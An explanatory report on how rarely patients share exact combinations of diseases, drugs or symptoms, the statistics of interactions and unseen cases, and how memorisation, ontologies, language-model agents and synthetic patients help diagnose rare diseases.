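The best-known count comes from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Sorace and colleagues found in 2011 that about 32 million Medicare patients had more than two million different combinations of diseases, according to Rezaee, LeRoy and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the High Prevalence of Low-Prevalence Chronic Disease Combinations*. The less common combinations accounted for 79% of spending and 32% of patients, which is about 10 million people, or roughly five per combination.

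The result doesn't depend much on where one draws the line between common and uncommon. LeRoy, Wasserman and White (2013), in *Research Addressing the HHS Strategic Framework on Multiple Chronic Conditions*, report that the 27% of patients outside the 250 most common combinations accounted for about 75% of spending. (A separate 32% of patients had none of the listed conditions and accounted for 6% of spending.)

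Many of these rare combinations consist only of common illnesses. Rezaee and colleagues give the example of a patient with high blood pressure, high blood fats, chronic back pain and depression. Collecting more patients with each of the four illnesses is easy, but few of them will have all four and nothing else.

MaCurdy and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Challenges in Controlling Medicare Spending*, show how quickly patients spread across different combinations of illnesses as their illnesses accumulate. They sorted the diagnoses of 32.9 million Medicare patients in 2009 into 44 illnesses and recorded each patient's combination each month.

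| Illnesses at the same time | Possible combinations | Combinations seen | Average patient-months per combination seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 946 | 932 | 52,358 |
| 3 | 13,244 | 10,784 | 2,270 |
| 4 | 135,751 | 60,332 | 214 |
| 5 | 1,086,008 | 175,975 | 41 |
| 6 | 7,059,052 | 305,757 | 14 |

The data contain nearly every pair of illnesses but only 4% of the possible sets of six. The averages overstate how much data there is on the rarer sets, because a few common combinations account for many of the patient-months, and one patient can contribute up to 12. The 8.7 million patients with diabetes had more than a million combinations of illnesses. A finer list of 71 categories, which separates degrees of severity, gave 3.3 million. Patients whose illnesses changed during the year count more than once in these figures.

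In English hospital records, the number of combinations also depends on how finely researchers describe a patient. *Multimorbidity combinations, costs of hospital care and potentially preventable emergency admissions* (Stokes, Guthrie and colleagues, 2021) covers 8.4 million hospital patients, of whom 2.7 million had at least two of 28 chronic conditions. Those 2.7 million had 63,124 different combinations. With a list of 15 conditions, the number fell to 5,869. The most common combination, diabetes with high blood pressure, occurred in 171,420 patients. Of the ten combinations with the highest cost per patient, nine occurred in only one patient each and the other in two.

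*Combinations of multiple long term conditions and risk of hospital admission* (Islam, Shabnam and colleagues, 2024) covered 48,253,125 people, almost the whole adult population of England. The study found more than 52,000 combinations from a list of 19 conditions, and more than 500,000 from a list of 59. During its four winter months, 176,895 people died, an average of only about three per combination even with the shorter list. The researchers therefore reported the ten most important combinations for hospital admission and the ten most important for death, instead of estimating a risk for every combination.

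A short list of conditions hides differences between patients. MaCurdy and Bhattacharya point out that a very simple system might put early and late-stage cancer together. A longer list preserves such differences but leaves fewer patients in each combination. Real records also contain test results, doses and dates, so they describe patients in much finer detail than any of these lists.

A combination also becomes rarer when a count excludes people who have other conditions as well. In Schiltz's survey, 12.4% of adults had both high blood pressure and high blood fats, with or without other conditions. Li (2025), in *Prevalence of Multiple Chronic Conditions Among Adults in the All of Us Research Program*, counted people who had only those two from a list of 58 conditions. This was the most common combination among people aged 65 to 74 with at least two conditions, but only 200 of 35,549 (0.6%)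 had it. About 41% of all 242,828 participants had six or more conditions. Li counted a condition as present after a single diagnosis code, which probably inflates these numbers.

A model can sometimes learn without exact matches. For example, it can learn how high blood pressure and high blood fats act together from everyone who has both, provided their other illnesses don't change the effect.

### How often the next patient will be new

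Researchers can estimate how many combinations a dataset still lacks. Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network*, searched 11 databases from four countries, with about 250 million patient records, for people who had started treatment for one of three diseases and continued for at least three years. They listed each person's drugs in the order the person first took them, then counted the people whose sequence nobody else had.

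| Disease | Patients who qualified | Share with a unique drug sequence |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 1,182,792 | 24% |
| Depression | 264,841 | 11% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 327,110 | 10% |

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns these shares into a prediction:

chance that the next patient's combination is new ≈ *f*₁/*n*

Here *n* is the number of patients and *f*₁ is the number of combinations that exactly one patient has. If we remove a random patient with high blood pressure from the data, there is a 24% chance that no remaining patient has the same sequence, because 24% of these patients have a unique sequence. A new patient from the same population is in the same position as the removed one, so the chance that their sequence is new is also about 24%.

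A further 1,000 patients would therefore add roughly 240 sequences that the databases did not contain. The rate falls as the data grow, but after more than a million patients it was still about one new sequence for every four patients.

Dataset size is clearly not the only influence. There were 3.6 times as many patients with high blood pressure as with diabetes, yet the share with a unique sequence was more than twice as high among the patients with high blood pressure. Diabetes treatment was more uniform. Three quarters of patients started with metformin, and 29% took only metformin. Doctors had no standard first choice for high blood pressure.

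Hripcsak and colleagues found that, among the 1.18 million patients with high blood pressure who met their study's conditions, almost a quarter took a sequence of drugs that nobody else in the group took. They overstate this result when they write that these patients would find nobody like themselves in a population of 250 million. Their count also treats patients who took the same drugs in a different order as different. They suspect that much of the variety reflects doctors' habits and trial and error, so many unique sequences may have no medical significance.

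*Depression is not a consistent syndrome* examined 3,703 outpatients starting treatment for depression in STAR*D, a large American trial. They had 1,030 different symptom profiles, and 501 of these belonged to one patient each. The Good–Turing estimate, 501/3,703, gives the next patient about a 14% chance of having a profile that nobody in the trial had reported. Another 363 profiles had between two and five patients each, so between 33% and 63% of patients had a profile that at most four others shared, although all of them had the same diagnosis.

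The estimate assumes that the next patient comes from the same population as the others. A new drug, a new disease or a hospital in another country would make unseen combinations more likely. The estimate also gives only the total chance of seeing a new combination, not which combinations are missing or how common each one is.

### What it means to find no cases

Sometimes a dataset contains patients with a combination, but none of them had the outcome of interest. An observed rate of zero does not mean that the risk is zero. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients has the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

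(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If none of n patients has a reaction, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 118 patients take the same three drugs and none has a dangerous reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 2.5%, or one in 40, which doctors would want to know about. With four patients and no reactions, the rule is too rough, and the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 53%.

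The rule also applies to symptom combinations. If none of 118 million patients has a particular combination, it could still affect up to one person in 39 million, or about 200 people worldwide if the rest of the world resembles the patients in the data. In a group that makes up 3% of the dataset, it could affect up to one person in 1.2 million.

### When a rare combination matters

A model can sometimes predict the effect of a combination that is missing from its training data. Suppose 4% of patients have a bad fall each year. One drug raises the risk by 2 percentage points and another by 3. If the effects add up, patients who take both have a risk of 9%. In a dataset of 118 million patients, with 1% on each drug, a model can learn each effect from 1.18 million people, even if no patient takes both.

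Now suppose the risk of severe dizziness from taking both drugs is 20%. The extra 11 points are an interaction, the part of the combined effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Only the 11,800 patients who take both drugs provide information about it, however many others take just one.

For a combination of three drugs, much of the risk may come from the three individual effects and the three interactions between pairs. A model can learn all six from larger groups of patients. It needs data from the 118 patients who take all three drugs only if the combination has an effect that no pair of them would cause.

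Whether an interaction exists also depends on how the model combines effects. Suppose the risk is 4% with neither of two diseases, 8% with the first alone and 12% with the second alone. For people with both diseases, a model that adds risks predicts 16%, one that multiplies them predicts 24%, and logistic regression, which adds effects on the log-odds scale, predicts 22%. If the true figure is 22%, logistic regression can predict it correctly without data from patients who have both diseases. A developer can therefore sometimes get around the shortage of data by choosing a model that matches how the effects combine, but cannot check that choice directly without patients who have the combination.

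Many diseases and treatments interact. Rezaee and colleagues note that strict control of blood sugar, a common aim in type 2 diabetes, may be wrong for a patient who also has Alzheimer's disease. MaCurdy and Bhattacharya describe how a standard heart failure drug can be unsuitable for patients who take certain painkillers for another illness.

Costs also rise faster than the number of illnesses. In MaCurdy and Bhattacharya's data, Medicare paid an average of $424 a month for patients with one illness and $3,909 for those with five, compared with $2,120 if costs rose in proportion. Part of the difference may arise because people with five illnesses tend to have more expensive ones, so it does not isolate the effect of interactions between illnesses.

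In the same data, cost rises in a regular pattern, with each illness after the second adding about $140 to the monthly cost of every illness the patient has. This rule predicts $4,225 for five illnesses, about 8% above the actual figure. A model could learn this pattern from all patients and apply it to combinations missing from its training data. But the pattern describes averages, and a particular pair of illnesses or drugs may be far more dangerous than the average pair.

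Like errors in a small patient group, a mistake about one rare combination barely changes a model's overall score. Together, such mistakes could still affect many people, because the Medicare figures suggest that about a third of patients have an uncommon combination.

### How many patients an interaction needs

Interactions are hard to detect even when the combination is common. In the simplest case, a balanced design, *N* patients fall into four equal groups with factor A only, factor B only, both or neither. A factor can be a drug, a disease or a symptom. If the outcome is a measurement such as blood pressure, with standard deviation σ within each group, the average for a group of *m* patients has a variance of σ²/*m*.

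The main effect of A is the average of the *N*/2 patients with A minus the average of the *N*/2 without it. The variances of the two averages add up:

variance of the main effect = σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*

The interaction is the effect of A in patients with B minus the effect of A in patients without B. It uses four averages, each from only *N*/4 patients:

variance of the interaction = 4 · σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*

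The estimate of the interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of the main effect, so its margin of error is twice as wide. A study therefore needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction of the same size as the main effect. Detecting an interaction half as large requires halving the margin of error, which quadruples the number of patients again, to 16 times as many as for the main effect.

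For example, suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points on average and σ is 20. The table gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the study should detect | Effect of the drug without B | Effect of the drug with B | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 points | 5 | 5 | about 500 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 2.5 | 7.5 | about 2,000 |
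| Interaction of 2.5 points | 3.75 | 6.25 | about 8,000 |

Interactions are much harder to estimate from health records than from a balanced design. If A and B each affect 1% of patients independently, only one patient in 10,000 has both, and this group determines almost all of the interaction's variance. In 118 million records, the variance is about σ²/1,180,000 for the main effect of A and σ²/11,600 for the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes about 100 times as many patients as detecting the main effect, and detecting one half as large takes about 400 times as many. For an interaction between three such factors, the variance is about σ²/118, so detecting one as large as the main effect takes roughly 10,000 times as many.

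These figures apply only if researchers already know which interaction to look for. With 100 findings there are 4,950 pairs, and testing all of them at the 5% level would produce about 250 false discoveries if no interactions existed. Keeping the chance of even one false discovery at about 5% requires a stricter threshold, and therefore about 3.5 times as many patients for each pair. Islam and colleagues cited the same problem as a reason not to test all 52,000 combinations in England, where about 2,600 would have passed the 5% test by chance.

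## Ways to recognise a rare combination from few or no past cases

Doctors can recognise a disease they have never seen in a patient from a description in a textbook or by a colleague. Similarly, when few or no past patients had exactly the same findings, models can use records of similar patients, medical reference databases and published case reports. Researchers mostly test these methods on rare diseases, because each produces a combination of findings that few people share. The tests measure how often a method names a disease that doctors have already described, which is easier than finding a pattern nobody has noticed.

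### Sharing information between similar findings

Many models represent each finding as a short list of numbers. Training gives similar numbers to findings that occur in similar patients or have similar effects, and the model calculates how two findings act together from their numbers. In one simple design, the interaction between findings *i* and *j* on the log-odds scale is

interaction = *v*_i1 · *v*_j1 + *v*_i2 · *v*_j2 + …

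where *v*_i1 is the first number for finding *i*, and so on. With 100 findings and five numbers each, the model has 500 numbers to learn instead of 4,950 separate interactions. It can then calculate an interaction for every pair, including pairs that no patient in the data has.

Suppose a blood thinner has the numbers (1, 0) and a common painkiller has (0.7, 0.1). Their interaction is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.7, which doubles the odds of bleeding on top of the drugs' separate effects. A rarely prescribed painkiller that resembles the common one in other patients will get similar numbers, so the model will predict about the same increase for it, even if nobody has taken it with the blood thinner. This prediction is right if the two painkillers act alike. If the rare one also stops the body from breaking down the blood thinner, the true risk is much higher, and data on other drugs would not reveal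 it.

*A deep learning transformer model predicts high rates of undiagnosed rare disease* presents a medical model of this kind, RarePT. Its input is a person's age, sex and all recorded diagnoses. In training, the researchers hide one diagnosis and any closely related ones, and the model predicts whether the person has that diagnosis. A single network does this for every diagnosis, so what it learns from common diseases can help with rare ones. People without the diagnosis count as not having the disease, unless a related diagnosis makes their status uncertain. This mislabels people who have the disease but no record of it or a related condition, and such people are more common in groups that doctors test less often.

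### Memorising patients seen once

A model can also learn from a single patient by memorising the case. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate models often have to do this. The paper defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct label if the case is in the training data) − P(correct label if it is not)

If a model labels a patient correctly 95% of the time when it has trained on that patient and 10% of the time otherwise, the memorisation score is 0.85.

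The argument starts from long-tailed data, in which many individually rare patterns together make up a sizeable share of cases. Any dataset from such a population contains patterns with exactly one example. Some of these are outliers, so rare that another such patient may never appear. Others are merely atypical and will appear again. The difference matters, for example, in an invented dataset of 100,000 patients, drawn from a population in which outliers and atypical patterns each account for 1% of patients.

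| | Atypical patterns | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different patterns | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| How common each one is | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Patterns with exactly one patient in the data | 368 | 999 |
| Patterns with no patient in the data | 368 | 999,000 |
| People among the next 100,000 patients who match a pattern seen once | 368 | 1 |

Memorising the 368 atypical cases helps 368 of the next 100,000 patients, and memorising the 999 outliers helps one. But nothing in the data distinguishes the two kinds, so a model can help the 368 only by memorising all 1,367. Feldman proves that the extra error from failing to do so is at least τ times the number of single cases the model gets wrong, where

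τ = average of *α*²(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1) / average of *α*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1)

*α* is how common a pattern is, *n* is the number of training cases, and the averages run over all patterns. τ is the expected frequency of a pattern that has appeared exactly once. In the example it is about 0.27/*n*, so getting all 1,367 cases wrong adds about 0.37 percentage points to the error. Feldman's own example has a heavier tail, with 50,000 patterns and 50,000 training cases. About 17% of the cases are the only example of their pattern. The best possible error is about 15%, and a model that fails to learn these cases has an error about seven percentage points higher.

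The argument is encouraging for patients whose combination has been seen once before, but it assumes that everyone with the same pattern has the same correct answer. That assumption suits diagnosis better than risk prediction. If 20% of people with a combination are admitted to hospital, one past patient suggests a risk of either 0% or 100%.

The recorded label also has to be correct. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled case and a useful rare case look statistically the same during training. The labels of many similar patients can outweigh one mistake, but a patient with no similar cases has no other labels to correct it. If doctors misdiagnose some groups more often, memorisation will preserve those mistakes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors can make a model worse when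 many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Memorisation alone cannot help a model recognise the 368 atypical patterns that no patient in the data has. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can sometimes combine memorised rare examples to handle a new mixture of their features. Feldman's theory also predicts that methods that limit memorisation, including those that protect patients from re-identification, will reduce accuracy most for the less frequent groups.

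### Matching findings to medical knowledge

Some diagnostic tools compare a patient's findings with descriptions of diseases in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of abnormalities arranged from general to specific, and need no data from past patients. A disease that doctors have seen only a few times can have as full a description as a common one.

Phenomizer, a widely used tool from 2009, gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. A finding's weight, called its information content, is −ln(share of diseases that have it). In an invented example, a patient has an absent kneecap and short stature. Of the 8,000 diseases in the database, 10 involve an absent kneecap (weight 6.7) and 2,000 involve short stature (weight 1.4).

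A patient has short stature and an absent kneecap. Disease X has an absent kneecap and slow weight gain, so its closest match for short stature is the general category "abnormal growth", which covers 4,000 diseases and has a weight of 0.7. Disease Y has short stature and a misplaced kneecap, so its closest match for the absent kneecap is "abnormal kneecap", which covers 100 diseases and has a weight of 4.4. The average weight across the patient's two symptoms is 3.7 for X and 2.9 for Y, so X ranks higher.

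SHEPHERD, a system from Harvard, adds machine learning to this kind of knowledge. It starts from a knowledge graph, a network whose links record which findings, genes and diseases go together. According to *PhenoKG* (2025), the model first learns to predict links in the graph, which gives each finding, gene and disease a position in a shared space. It then learns to rank genes for a patient by placing the patient near the gene responsible. Its developers trained it only on simulated patients.

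Zitnik Lab's *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* describes the test of SHEPHERD on 465 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), an American programme for people whom doctors have been unable to diagnose. The patients had 299 different diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one patient. SHEPHERD ranked the responsible gene first for 40% of patients, and the gene's average rank was 3.5. This is strong evidence that a model can identify the cause of a disease without training on any real patients who have it.

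The task was still easier than diagnosis from scratch, because SHEPHERD can start from candidate genes picked out by sequencing. In *Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025), it ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of simulated patients and 10.3% of real patients from another collection, MyGene2. These patients differ from the UDN patients, and the candidate lists probably differ too. The same paper reports that four genes accounted for about 75% of the cases behind one set of scores, so a tool can score well by favouring those genes.

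Zitnik Lab reports strong results across disease areas, hospitals and years of diagnosis, but these do not show whether the system works equally well for patients of different ancestry.

Knowledge-based tools can be tested on some of the same data they were built from. A published report on a child with a rare disease can serve as a test case and also supply some of the findings in the database's description of that disease, so the tool partly matches the child with a description of the same child. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured the effect on about 10,300 published cases. For 75% of them, the disease description cited the paper that the case came from, and for 20% that paper was the description's only source. Phenomizer ranked the right disease first in 44.8% of cases, but in only 12.2% after the team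 removed every entry based solely on the test case's own paper.

The correction reasonably simulates encountering a disease before the paper about the patient exists, though it may be a little too strict, since a real patient can benefit from a description based on one earlier patient. SHEPHERD's knowledge graph could have the same problem if any of its links came from papers about the test patients.

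### Language models that search the literature

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text, including medical papers, so they can suggest a diagnosis directly from a description of the patient. They do best when they can also search for information. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, DeepRare. It turns doctors' notes into HPO terms, searches the web and a database of solved cases, and runs existing matching tools. A language model combines the results into a first list of diseases. The system then searches for information on each disease and checks whether it fits the patient. If none fits, it collects more evidence and tries again.

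Across eight collections of cases, DeepRare ranked the right disease first 57% of the time on average, compared with 33% for the best language model without these tools. Its score was 78% on 40 cases from research papers, which tend to describe typical cases well, and 29% on 1,875 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV.

DeepRare's best-known result is a comparison with five doctors, each with at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. On 163 patients from a Shanghai hospital, DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the doctors. With five suggestions, the figures were 78.5% and 65.6%. The doctors could use search engines but not AI. Both sides received only a list of HPO terms, so the doctors could not examine the patient or ask questions. The team had excluded 37 of the original 200 cases because doctors judged that they contained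 too little information.

Three specialists reviewed 200 of DeepRare's failures and attributed 41% to weighing findings wrongly, such as treating a common antibody result as more informative than a very low level of a particular enzyme. In another 38.5%, the system named a disease that looks almost the same as the correct one but has a different genetic cause. Only 2.5% came from factual errors in its reasoning.

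*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, a system that follows written instructions the team refined over 42 rounds. In each round, a model diagnosed 50 practice cases, a second model criticised its reasoning, and clinicians decided which changes to accept. The instructions cover when to consult gene databases and medical papers and when to reconsider the leading diagnosis. liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first in 59.3% of 1,243 published cases, compared with 26.5% for the same language model alone. The gain was about as large for diseases that were not among the practice cases.

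The most striking gain was on 150 cases of diseases missing from a standard index of rare diseases, a rough sign that a disease is newly described. Under strict scoring, the model was right in 6% of these cases on its own, 31% with access to databases and papers, and 61% with the full instructions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the system can find diagnoses that the model alone could not recall. However, the test cases come from published papers and the system can search PubMed, the main index of medical papers, so it may have found the reports on the test patients themselves.

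The results on less public patients support this suspicion but don't prove it. Among 515 UDN patients, liteOdyssey's first answer was correct in 20.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. These patients are also harder to diagnose, since standard investigations had failed for all of them. Doctors who reviewed a sample without knowing which system had produced each answer accepted more answers as exact than the automatic scoring did, 31.8% and 26.6% respectively. Even in this test, the systems could have had access to some of the answers, because the UDN shares the findings and responsible genes behind its diagnoses in a public database.

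Jiang and colleagues tested language models without any search and with the shared papers removed from Phenomizer's database. They then combined the two ranked lists:

score = *w*/(rank in Phenomizer's list) + (1 − *w*)/(rank in the language model's list)

A disease missing from one list gets zero for that list's part of the score. With *w* at 0.5, a disease that the language model ranks first and Phenomizer ranks fifth scores 0.6. Phenomizer's first choice scores only 0.5 if the language model did not list it. A small network sets *w* for each patient from features such as how closely the lists agree.

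| System and test cases | Number of cases | Right disease first | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare, Shanghai hospital patients | 163 | 64.4% | Five doctors: 54.6% |
| liteOdyssey, published cases, with search | 1,243 | 59.3% | Language model alone: 26.5% |
| liteOdyssey, UDN patients, with search | 515 | 20.4% | Language model alone: 16.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, published cases, no search | 2,227 | 21.8% | Before combining the lists: 16.6% |

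The rows differ in patients, models and scoring, but much of the accuracy on published cases seems to depend on finding relevant text. Searching is also useful in a clinic, but it won't find a published report of a new patient's own case.

Test cases may also have been in a language model's training text, which is almost impossible to rule out for published reports. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 language models on medical cases and found that they consistently did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), extra training on medical cases improved results on similar cases but often worsened results at a new hospital. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised particular links between symptoms and diseases.

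Giving a language model a larger role does not always help. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, found that letting a language model reorder a shortlist of 30 diseases improved accuracy by 16 percentage points on metabolic diseases but made it much worse on cases from published reports, leaving overall accuracy about the same. For 30% of patients, the shortlist did not include the right disease, so reordering could not help.

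### Whether doctors do better with a language model

Few studies measure what happens when doctors use these systems. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of RaDaR, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The researchers assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, and gave each doctor five cases from their own specialty. Among the 76 who finished, doctors with RaDaR diagnosed 49% of cases correctly, compared with 28% for those with internet search alone. Without any help, both groups had diagnosed about 12% correctly.

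RaDaR also made doctors more confident when they were wrong. Doctors were highly confident in 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses in the RaDaR group and 27.1% in the control group. That is about 33 confident mistakes per 100 cases with RaDaR and 20 without, even though total mistakes fell from 72 to 51. Doctors who are confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for the right one.

In a separate analysis, the team gave RaDaR the records of 113 patients visit by visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the final diagnosis at an earlier visit than the one where doctors first recorded suspecting it. It could list up to ten diseases each time, so doctors would have had to decide which to follow up. On patients from four hospitals in China and Singapore, RaDaR's top five included the right disease in 48% to 84% of cases. At the three Chinese hospitals, accuracy dropped sharply when the model received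 only HPO terms, a fixed vocabulary that loses much of what doctors write, instead of the full notes. At one of them, it fell from 67% to 35%.

These private hospital records are better evidence than published cases because they are unlikely to have been in any model's training text. Measuring false alarms also requires patients without a rare disease. *RareLens* (2026) describes a collection built partly for this purpose, in which 114,689 of the 157,525 real cases do not involve a rare disease. Most other tests include only patients who turned out to have a rare disease, so they suit a specialist clinic better than a family doctor's surgery.

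ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes a study in which an AI model helped diagnose people who had gone years without an answer. Aggie 96's *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026) puts the number at 18 children. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of patients the model was tried on.

The main results for DeepRare, liteOdyssey and RaDaR are broken down by type of disease, such as how rare it is or which organ it affects, but not by ethnic group. For example, DeepRare's first diagnosis was correct in 66% of kidney and urinary cases and 31% of lung cases. The results therefore don't show whether a rare disease is harder to recognise in a patient from an ethnic minority. Such a gap could well arise if doctors wrote the disease descriptions mostly from patients of one ancestry.

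### Finding a similar patient or that patient's doctor

For some decisions, one similar patient is enough. Epic's Look-Alikes tool searches Cosmos, which now covers 310 million patients, for people with a similar set of symptoms. It does not show their identities, but when a match is strong, a doctor can contact the doctors who treated the similar patient, according to Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group that uses the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *Allegheny Health Network turns to Epic’s “Look-Alikes” tool* reports that doctors can also flag cases they have solved, and that the tool tracks symptoms of 37 rare diseases, out of more than 7,000 known.

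Stanford Medicine (2021) describes a child with mononeuritis multiplex, an inflammation of the nerves that is very rare in children. The doctors planned several expensive and invasive tests. A search of records found more than 100 similar children whose treatment had worked, and the result guided the child's care.

The value of such a search depends on how completely the records describe each patient. Suppose a patient has four findings that each affect 1% of people independently, so one person in 100 million has all four. The table shows the chance of finding at least one match among 310 million patients.

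| Situation | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All records are complete | 3.1 | 95% |
| Each finding is on record for 70% of those who have it | 0.74 | 52% |
| Each finding is on record for 50% of those who have it | 0.19 | 18% |
| Complete records, but the match has to come from a group with 3% of the patients | 0.09 | 9% |

A dataset this large will therefore often contain someone with a very unusual combination. A single case is far too little to estimate a risk from, but it gives a doctor someone to call. Patients with sparse records are the hardest to find, and a doctor whose own patient has a sparse record has less information to search with. Epic's description includes no figures for how often a match leads to a correct diagnosis, or for which patients it does.

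Diagnostic models can use past patients in the same way. According to figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite, DeepRare's first diagnosis was correct in 39.5% of 370 published cases without its database of 67,795 solved cases, and in 52% to 56% with it. This gain is hard to interpret because the test cases were published, so the database could include patients from the same family or the same paper.

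### Synthetic patients

When there are too few real patients to learn from, developers can generate artificial ones, most simply from a disease description. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* treats each disease's list of HPO findings as one standard patient. It then makes variants by blending two patients, replacing some findings with more general ones, or adding unrelated findings. A model trained on these variants learns to recognise the disease from an incomplete or untidy record.

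For RaDaR, Chen and colleagues had language models write 104,666 realistic case histories from reference descriptions of rare diseases, and added them to 49,170 real case reports. In tests with a smaller model, training on synthetic cases alone gave an accuracy of 39.1%, slightly above the 37.6% from real cases alone. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones helped most for diseases with no real training case, raising accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. The real reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the synthetic cases raised this to 33%.

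Accuracy grew in proportion to *m*^0.082, where *m* is the number of synthetic cases per disease, between 1 and 30. Ten times as many cases would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 36%. At outside hospitals the exponent was 0.056, so the same increase would raise 30% to about 34%. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases still had no training cases of either kind, because no suitable descriptions of them existed.

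Synthetic patients work here because the descriptions add information about which findings belong together, which doctors have already worked out, and the generator turns that knowledge into examples. It cannot supply an interaction that appears neither in the real data nor in medical knowledge. In the earlier example, two drugs would give patients a 9% risk if their effects added up, but the true risk for people on both is 20%. If no real patient took both, a generator that adds the effects could produce a million synthetic patients on both drugs, about 90,000 of whom would have the bad outcome. A model trained on them would estimate the risk at 9% with a very narrow margin of error, even though the true risk is 20%.

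Information theory has a general form of this limit, called the data-processing inequality:

*I*(truth; synthetic data) ≤ *I*(truth; real data and medical knowledge)

*I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A generator can put the information it starts with into a more useful form, but it cannot add to what that information reveals about patients.

The same holds for under-observed groups. If a disease looks different in a group that the descriptions overlook, generating more synthetic patients will only repeat the usual picture. Test cases may also leak into the synthetic data, because the language model that writes it may have learned from the published reports later used for testing. Chen and colleagues used private hospital records and rephrased versions of the published cases to reduce this risk, but accept that they cannot rule out leaks in the public tests.

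### Finding a pattern that nobody has described

These tests include only patients whom doctors eventually diagnosed, because scoring requires a known answer. Zitnik Lab estimates that about 70% of people who seek a diagnosis for a suspected genetic disease remain without one. Some of them have a known disease that doctors missed, and the tools above might find it. Others have a disease that has no name yet. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers describe 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year.

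SHEPHERD comes closest to handling such patients. It can describe an unfamiliar disease by its position relative to known ones, and the Zitnik Lab reports that SHEPHERD found the correct diagnosis for some patients with newly discovered diseases. It relies on links that researchers have already made between findings and genes, which it extends to new cases.

Discovery usually takes several patients with something in common. *Joint multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis* describes a combined analysis of the genomes of many undiagnosed patients, together with a review of their symptoms, which confirmed known diagnoses and revealed new links between genes and diseases. A rough calculation shows why pooling works for genes. Suppose 500 patients have 50 new, damaging mutations between them, scattered at random over 20,000 genes of equal size. The expected number of pairs of mutations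 in the same gene is

(50 × 49 / 2) / 20,000 ≈ 0.06

For three patients with damaging mutations in the same gene, the number expected by chance is about 0.00005. So if three unrelated patients with similar symptoms have damaging mutations in one gene, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though three is a tiny sample.

It is fairly easy to estimate how often random mutations hit a gene, but harder to estimate how often symptoms, diseases and drugs occur together by chance, because that depends on age, frailty and how often each patient sees a doctor. Three patients with the same four symptoms may share an undiscovered disease or may only be frail, and a model may have no reliable way to tell which from the dataset.

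## Building larger and more inclusive datasets, and the privacy cost

Synthetic patients and medical knowledge can't replace records of patients nobody has described, so developers still look for more real records. They can use the records of a whole population, send their analysis to hospitals that keep their own data, recruit extra volunteers from small groups, or start new collections in places with little data. These approaches help different patients, but all create a privacy risk that is highest for people with unusual records.

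### How many cases each approach adds

The table shows how many patients each approach would supply if every case were on record. The example is a group that makes up 1% of the population and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 in every group.

| Approach | Patients from the group | Of whom have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 volunteers, in proportion to the population | 1,000 | 0.1 |
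| 100,000 volunteers, with the group raised to 20% | 20,000 | 2 |
| Records of a country of 57 million people | 570,000 | 57 |
| Network of databases with 250 million patients | 2.5 million | 250 |
| 1,000 cases from specialist clinics, 20% of them from the group | 200 | 200 |

Over-recruiting an underrepresented group works well for common conditions. If a disease affects one person in ten, raising the group's share of a 100,000-person dataset from 1% to 20% increases the number of cases in the group from 100 to 2,000. Over-recruitment does little for rare diseases, which need either very large datasets or collections built around the disease.

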